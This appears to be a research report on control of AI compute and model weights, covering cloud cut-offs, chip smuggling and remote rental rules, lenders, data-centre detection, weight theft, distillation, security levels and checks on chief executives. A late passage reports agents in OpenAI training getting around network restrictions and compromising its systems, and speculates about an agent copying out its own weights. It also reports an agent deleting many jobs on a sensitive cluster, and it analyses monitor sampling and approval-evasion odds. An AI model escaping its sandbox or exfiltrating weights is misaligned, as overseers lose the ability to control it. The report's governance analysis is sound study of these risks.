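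Microsoft acted more slowly against an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said this was because Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands soon after the first report, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

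Microsoft said it had investigated by reading its own business records, without looking at what the customer stored. It seems to have learned of the surveillance mainly from journalists. A provider that respects its customers' privacy may therefore know how much compute a developer uses but little about what it is used for. This limits the provider's ability to stop misuse and to interfere.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions, although Nayara was in India and had paid for its licences. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Microsoft then said it was discussing with the EU how to keep them running.

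A frontier developer would find it harder to recover than the Israeli unit or Nayara, because it would have to find hundreds of thousands of scarce chips. The Israeli unit mostly needed storage, which many companies offer, and Nayara got its old service back. The Parler dispute is the most worrying precedent for a developer, because no notice period, however long, would have protected Parler once Amazon alleged a breach. Amazon could, however, point to specific posts and a written rule. A provider that invented a breach would risk heavy damages and frighten its other customers.

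### Dependence in both directions

SpaceX would lose a large share of its revenue by cutting off Anthropic. An unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that SpaceX's AI division spent $16.4 billion on investment in the same quarter. SpaceX therefore needs steady income as well as new borrowing or cash from elsewhere.

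Musk seems to have accepted renting out compute. In August he temporarily renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. An analyst told the newspaper that renting out compute earned SpaceX substantially more than its own AI model, Grok. This makes SpaceX less likely to want all the chips back soon, though a more successful version of Grok could change that.

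The 90-day exit does not seem to have been aimed at Anthropic in particular. Google rents from SpaceX for $920 million a month, and its contract has a similar exit after 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. A flexible contract also suits a tenant that expects cheaper chips or new data centres of its own.

Mutual dependence protects Anthropic least in a shortage, when it would most need the capacity, because SpaceX could quickly replace Anthropic's rent but Anthropic could not quickly replace the chips. The same clause would favour Anthropic in a glut. Musk's reply to Palihapitiya is therefore correct over the life of the contract, but it offers Anthropic little reassurance about a shortage.

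Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, so crippling it would reduce the value of their stakes. A provider that wanted to help its own models could still favour them slightly when allocating new chips, which would cost it far less than openly breaking with the developer and be harder to prove.

Anthropic's main defence is to use many suppliers. It has written software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and it has agreed to spend up to $86 billion with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This makes each supplier's share smaller, which reduces the loss in the hold-up formula. Anthropic can also replace a supplier more easily because it can use whatever type of chip is available.

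Even so, having several suppliers doesn't give a developer spare capacity if it is already using all of them fully. Anthropic warned investors that its other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. For example, if Anthropic had lost access to Amazon's Indiana campus at the end of 2025, it would probably have lost about two-fifths of its compute. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Such plans might rely on using compute more efficiently as well as finding more.

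Anthropic is also trying to depend less on companies that compete with it. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself, while outside partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the sites. The lease payments will total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. This would stop a rival from watching Anthropic's usage or giving its own models priority. Anthropic would still need the operators to keep the machines running, and the owners of the leased chips could try to take them back if Anthropic stopped paying.

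## Can compute be held through hidden owners, intermediaries or lenders?

The company invoiced for AI chips sometimes neither uses them nor can take them away from the user. Smugglers buy chips through front companies, Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they could not import, and investors own chips through companies created for a single deal. All three methods can hide who controls the compute, but a large data centre is much harder to hide.

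### Smuggling and front companies

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, relaxed the rules for some of these chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

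Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined two methods to reach its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then multiplies it by four because its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected. The result is 530,000.

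The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by their sales. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such vendors. The approach comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warned that sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

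| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter, building on CNAS | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resales | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
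| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Each confirmed chip implies ten smuggled chips if 10% are detected, but only 1.25 if 80% are. Epoch AI's two methods also use some of the same cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each, and it covers only one route.

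The largest prosecution concerns servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the manufacturer's co-founder Wally Liaw and its Taiwan manager Steven Chang arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in its own name. The company allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks in spring 2025.

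The defendants allegedly showed non-working replicas to the manufacturer's auditors who came to count the servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded a broker named Willy Sun and an associate using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is due in court in May 2027 and Sun faces sentencing that September. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

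In a smaller case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI estimates that 1,776 of these chips probably reached China. Since $160 million would buy more than 5,000 chips, most may never have arrived.

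Some front companies were unconvincing. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that the buyer in their case, Janford Realtor, was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. Punishments can also be light. Conspiring to break the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, but Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that a California court sentenced one Chinese national to a year and a day.

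Smuggling has put a lot of compute out of the US government's reach, but there is little evidence that it has given any one person or company a secret frontier-scale data centre. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The indictment in the Super Micro case does not identify the final buyers, who could be much larger.

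### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can still use it by sending data to a country where the chip is available. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take the results home.

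Such rentals could involve several intermediaries. The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that Aivres, a server maker partly owned by a Chinese company on a US blacklist, had sold about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat, the owner on record, already had a customer that was to use the chips, the Shanghai developer INF Tech.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this trade grew. An October 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention rented computing, so companies assumed they could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that computing services were not subject to its rules.

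BIS reversed that position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the foreign data centre receiving them provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 758 H100s reach the threshold. INF Tech's Indonesian chips would total about seven times the threshold.

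Several provisions try to stop companies from getting round the limit:

- Splitting a cluster. The threshold covers all sites that operate as a single pool of computing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- Renting through someone else. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.
- Changing customers later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes.
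- Concealing the customer. Exporters must find out whether Chinese companies own or control a data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use.

Operators that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt from this control. Data centres may still provide chips to Chinese companies if the chips are used only to recommend products or content and the exporter reports it.

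The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, unless the transaction involves only approved companies.

BIS also maintains that part of the ban has existed since 2023, because a licence was already required for a Chinese company to use more than half of a data centre's computing. Nvidia seems to have anticipated this interpretation. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could meet Nvidia's condition and still need a licence under the new rule, because 49% of a large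 data centre is far more than 758 chips.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and Congress has not passed the bill.

Press reports suggest that some of China's strongest developers depend on computing power rented abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres. It described DeepSeek as an exception because the company had built up a stock of Nvidia chips before the restrictions.

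These reports do not establish how much of China's AI compute is abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 can be rented commercially by customers of any nationality. If Chinese companies rented a twentieth of these, they would be renting 450,000, equal to about two-fifths of the number they officially own.

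A Chinese developer has less control over a rented chip than a smuggled one, because the company renting it out can cut off access and the US government can put pressure on that company. If the new rule works, some developers may turn to smuggled chips, which were less attractive when renting seemed legal.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. No court has established what happened to the other 50,000 or so.

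### Lenders and special-purpose owners

Lenders have accepted AI chips as collateral since at least 2023, when CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s. In many such deals, the borrower is a special-purpose company that owns little except the chips and a contract to rent them to a customer. The customer's payments repay the lender even if the parent company fails. If the customer stops paying, the lender can claim the chips but usually not the parent company's other assets.

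xAI, now part of SpaceX, leased computing equipment through a deal with several layers of control. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a vehicle run by Valor Equity Partners. The vehicle was spending $5.4 billion on equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia sold the chips and also invested in the vehicle, so it owned part of the company that bought them. Bloomberg had earlier reported plans for a larger version of this arrangement to supply xAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

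As long as xAI pays, it decides how to use the chips. Apollo and Valor may get financial reports and a veto over selling or moving the equipment, as lenders and lessors commonly do, but they have no obvious way to choose whose models run on it.

If xAI stopped paying, Valor's vehicle would have the first claim, since an owner can normally end the lease and take back its equipment or rent it to someone else. If the vehicle then failed to repay its loan, Apollo's funds could enforce their security. The detailed terms are private, but under the commercial code that US states share, a secured lender can respond to a default by taking possession of the equipment or disabling it in place, and can sell it or lease it out. The lender must not breach the peace, so Apollo would need a court order if SpaceX locked the gate.

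A SpaceX bankruptcy would delay any seizure of the chips. When a company files for bankruptcy, US law automatically stops creditors from seizing its property or the equipment it leases unless a court allows it. SpaceX could therefore keep the chips running for some time after it stopped paying, though the court could order it to resume paying rent.

The lender would also find the chips hard to move. GB200 chips come in liquid-cooled racks that weigh well over a tonne, and few buildings have the power and plumbing to run thousands of them. Apollo would probably get the best price by leaving the chips in place and finding a new user, which would require SpaceX's cooperation. If the Valor chips were among those that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, Anthropic could lose capacity if SpaceX defaulted, unless the lenders had agreed to respect Anthropic's lease.

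Lenders generally prefer repayment to running a data centre. The risk is greater if someone buys the debt to get the chips. An investor who expected a default could buy the loan from the original lenders at a discount and then foreclose. Creditors usually file a public notice of their claim, but it often names only a bank acting as agent, so the investors behind the loan can remain private. The US Treasury made it easier to hide a purchaser's identity in March 2025, when it stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their real owners.

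Foreclosure would be a poor way to take over compute secretly. The borrower would know, other creditors could object, and the tenant would notice if its chips stopped working.

### What gives a data centre away

Electricity use is the hardest thing to conceal. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts a chip, which is slightly more than the average American home uses. The table adds 25% to this figure for cooling and other equipment, which is a rough assumption.

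| | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips at $25,000 each | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| Eight-chip servers | 125 | 12,500 |
| Power for the servers | 1.3 megawatts | 128 megawatts |
| Power for the whole site | 1.6 megawatts | 159 megawatts |
| American homes using as much | 1,300 | 130,000 |

Newer chips need less power for the same computing. Epoch AI's estimates for the Abilene campus work out at about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the computing equipment, so 100,000 H100-equivalents of that kind would draw about 80 megawatts before cooling.

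The smaller cluster could fit in part of an ordinary commercial building. Its electricity bill would look like that of a factory or a large office block, and its cooling units would not stand out on the roof. A utility would know how much power the building used, but not what the power was for. Someone could probably hide such a cluster for years, unless the chips' serial numbers or a member of staff revealed it.

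The larger cluster would need a high-voltage connection, its own substation and extensive cooling equipment. Satellite images would show construction over many months. Building it might take thousands of workers, as it did at Abilene. Delivering 12,500 servers would leave records with manufacturers, shippers and customs officers.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which can also be detected from the air. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American environmental group, flew over xAI's Colossus 1 with a thermal camera. The group found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15.

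A well-resourced owner could split 100,000 chips among a hundred inconspicuous buildings. Training one large model across them would be slow and difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running copies of a finished model would be much easier, since the chips in each building could work independently of the other buildings. Hidden compute is therefore more useful to someone who already has a model's weights than to someone who still has to train one.

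Power records could also have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case, because a fake server uses no electricity even if it carries a genuine serial number. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the Southeast Asian buyer also had too little room to store or use what it ordered. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could then check a data centre's power use against its chip imports.

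None of this physical evidence shows who is in control. Colossus 1 would have looked much the same from the air after Anthropic became its user. Outsiders learned of the change because the companies announced it.

### Chips that report where they are

Several proposals would make chips prove their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time *t* must come from within a distance

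*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require restricted chips to have some form of location verification before export. That December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays, starting with its Blackwell generation. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it would do little to catch buyers who intended to smuggle chips. The November 2026 rule relies mainly on licences, reports and customer checks.

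Nvidia has a commercial reason to be cautious about building tracking into its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, and Nvidia denied that any of its chips did. Buyers outside China might also hesitate to install hardware that reports to an American company.

Location checks would be most useful against the kind of fraud in the Super Micro case, because a replica has no key and a chip in China would respond too slowly. They would not reveal that a Chinese developer was renting a chip in Johor, or that a lender was about to take it over.

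## How can model weights come under personal or unauthorised control?

A model's weights are far easier to carry away than the chips that run them. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In general,

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Rounding each parameter to half a byte halves the file size but usually reduces quality somewhat. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic calls its weights "multi-terabyte", so a frontier model is probably a few times larger than this example.

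Running the model properly requires enough chip memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the one-terabyte model needs two standard servers with eight H100s each. The 16 chips would cost about $400,000. Nvidia's newer chips each have more than twice as much memory, so one server is enough. Serving millions of customers still takes a data centre, because each server can handle only a limited number of requests at once.

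To run a stolen model, a thief needs its architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together) as well as the weights file and computing power. The American research organisation RAND (2024) noted that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. It also put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or under $7 per million words.

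Someone with a stolen copy of the model and one or two servers could keep many tasks running day and night, such as searching a particular company's software for flaws. They could also remove the model's safeguards by training it further, which often takes very little compute, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). They could not take over the developer's customers, run millions of agents or train a better model. By comparison, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equal to more than 100,000 such pairs of servers. The stolen copy would also fall behind as the developer released newer models.

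### Executives, employees and contractors

A chief executive can misuse a model without stealing it, by telling an engineer to run a version without the usual filters and describing the work as research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privileged access" for insiders' access to a company's internal systems, which may lack the safeguards of the public versions. The paper concluded that companies appeared to have no real governance of such internal use.

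Employees with less authority would have to copy the weights or use them without permission. How easy this is depends on where the company keeps them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to confine them to data centres.

The best-documented insider theft at a leading AI company involved chip and data centre files rather than model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. From 2022 he copied hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Google found out only in December 2023. Such files are much smaller than model weights and harder to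 secure. RAND notes in a later report that weights can be kept in one secure place, while the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

Contractors have gained unauthorised use of a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few workers at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of the tip and closed the route the same day. It could cut the workers off only because they were using the model on Anthropic's own servers, and could not have done so if they had copied the weights.

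AI systems can be insiders too. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI responded by pausing some uses of frontier models in its research clusters, and says its stricter security has delayed its research. An agent with enough access could in principle copy out its own weights, either on its own or at an employee's request.

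### Outside theft, cloud hosts and licences

Anthropic's February report groups the ways a thief could obtain model weights into six categories, including employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins and cloud systems. The two best-known leaks of weights came from outsiders whom the developer had trusted with a copy, rather than through any of these routes. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept spreading, and in July it released the next version openly. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. RAND counts at least one of these cases, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

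Nobody has publicly documented the theft of a current frontier model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is some evidence that their defences work, though a theft could have gone unnoticed.

A developer that rents compute has to put its weights on other companies' machines. For Anthropic, these companies include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. People who run the servers and can enter the building have opportunities that ordinary spies lack. The online essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that hosting weights with these companies puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy, in which it promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The essay counts teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them.

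Whether Anthropic has broken its promise depends partly on whether a cloud provider's engineers count as insiders. The company excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it claims to stop, and defines them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The promise therefore covers the engineers only if they count as outsiders, and in that case it is hard to see how Anthropic could keep it with the hardware now on sale. The providers have strong reasons not to steal the weights, because Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and a proven theft would frighten their other cloud customers.

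Spreading work across many suppliers gives each one less leverage over Anthropic, but it also puts the weights in more places. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds providers whose security is uneven, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's latest assessment on the security blog ai.rud.is.

A developer also may not know how people use a model that a partner hosts legitimately. Anthropic's special models for American national security users run on Amazon's classified clouds. The users need security clearances, but in February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor what they did with the models.

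A licence can give a partner lasting rights to weights even if the two companies fall out. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft had the rights and the capability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. An agreement announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Anyone who captured OpenAI would therefore not have sole control of its models. But if OpenAI's foundation stopped OpenAI from using a model, it would still depend on a contract to stop Microsoft from using it.

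OpenAI does not give ordinary customers the weights of its most capable models. It offers these models to third parties through an API so that the weights stay under control, according to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without seeing its weights by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to produce similar answers. This process, called distillation, creates a new set of weights that the original developer cannot switch off and that may lack the original's safeguards. The copy is usually partial, because the competitor sees only the answers and needs a good model of its own to start from.

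eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* mentions Anthropic's claim that several Chinese developers have tried this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Closing an account stops further collection but does not retrieve the answers already taken.

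Anthropic calls a distillation attack successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the imitating model clearly better at risky tasks such as hacking, according to ai.rud.is. One defence is to show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Another uses a smaller model to paraphrase what the main model writes between steps of a task, since this text also reveals how the main model works. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. Those models learned much less about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them.

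If competitors can no longer learn much from a model's answers, or can no longer open accounts without proving who they are, stealing the weights could become more attractive by comparison. Anthropic gives this as another reason to expect more attempts at theft.

### RAND's security levels and what developers say they meet

In 2024 RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and proposed five security levels for model weights. Developers still use these levels.

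| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All copies on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people; software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers |
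| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its position, and it has narrowed what it promises about insiders. Until May 2025, its policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, when it first applied the standard to a model, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026). Its definition of sophisticated insiders includes anyone who can request access to the systems that process the weights,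 so the policy does not promise to protect the weights from many of the employees best placed to take them.

The February 2026 report says that Anthropic protects its weights against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. This falls short of SL3 on insiders, although some of Anthropic's controls go further than that level requires. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable states were still out of scope in August 2026, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can yet stop them. In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also admitted errors in its security processes, which it considered minor for that model but unacceptable for more capable ones.

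OpenAI has described similar defences, including access controls, limits on outbound data and programmes to detect risky insiders, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. These levels are targets, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has met them.

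Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry once models can replace a developer's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, because it fears that competitors with weaker protection would overtake it.

A group of security specialists is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep weights in special enclosures on a network with no outside connection. Security officials at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't commit either company to adopting it. The draft acknowledges that private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help.

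### Which defences bind a chief executive

Most of these protections are meant to stop spies and disgruntled employees. They may work much less well against a chief executive, who can often change the rules or dismiss the person who enforces them.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights. This two-person approval stops a lone engineer unless a colleague helps, but it is weaker if the person asking can choose who approves. Suppose that 20 people can approve a request and each has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a computer picked the approver at random, the chance would be 5% per request. The real chance when the person asking can choose is probably below 64%, because an executive who asked around would leave witnesses, but it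 could be higher if employees fear for their jobs.

Thiergart and colleagues would require a specially vetted custodian to take part in every operation on the weights. They suggest splitting a cryptographic key so that no single person can unlock the weights. This would constrain a chief executive if one keyholder answered to someone else, such as an independent board.

Logs only record misuse, but they can still deter a chief executive if no one inside the company can alter them and someone independent reads them. RAND's SL4 requires hardware protection for logs. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

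Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use was far from complete in 2026. In one incident recounted by ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged ran agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic discovered the problem only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. One of the company's monitors checked just 0.2% of some internal requests. If it picked them at random, someone making 100 such requests would have an 18% chance of having at least one checked. Even complete logs are not enough if staff don't recognise what matters in them. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

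Limiting how fast data can leave a network makes weights slower to steal. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second, but about nine days at ten megabits a second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this method highly effective and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues want physical limits on the connection itself, so that a thief who defeated every other defence still could not get the file out over the network. They acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

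A physical limit on how much data can leave the building applies to a chief executive as much as to anyone else, until staff change the equipment. It does not stop an executive from using the model inside the building and taking out only the results, such as a plan for a cyberattack that is a few pages long.

Secure hardware is the main defence against a cloud provider. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a chip, and the chip must prove which software it is running before it receives the key. The provider's staff can then maintain the server without being able to read the weights. Current chips do not fully achieve this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, whose makers do not claim that it resists physical attacks. Even perfect hardware would run any software the AI company had approved,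 so a chief executive who controlled the approvals could bypass the protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that, for models able to automate AI research, developers will probably need controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic has not promised to follow unilaterally. Its own commitments are weaker. Its safety roadmap lists preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself" as a goal, but the policy describes such goals as public targets, not firm promises.

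Anthropic makes one partial exception. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with such a model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety along the lines of its recommendations. That case would presumably include limits on the chief executive. Anthropic would decide for itself whether it was far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

Normally, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. At least 200 employees receive the full, unredacted risk report, which makes it harder to hide a known danger from the staff, but the report would not necessarily include an executive's secret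 use of a model.

Outside auditors do not depend on the chief executive for promotion, but so far they have little power to stop anything. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It also promises outside review of its risk reports if they are heavily redacted and concern models that can automate AI research, or if the trust asks. The reviewers may publish their criticism. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. This could help evaluators notice misuse, but they would see only what an employee sees, and an executive could keep a project from most employees.

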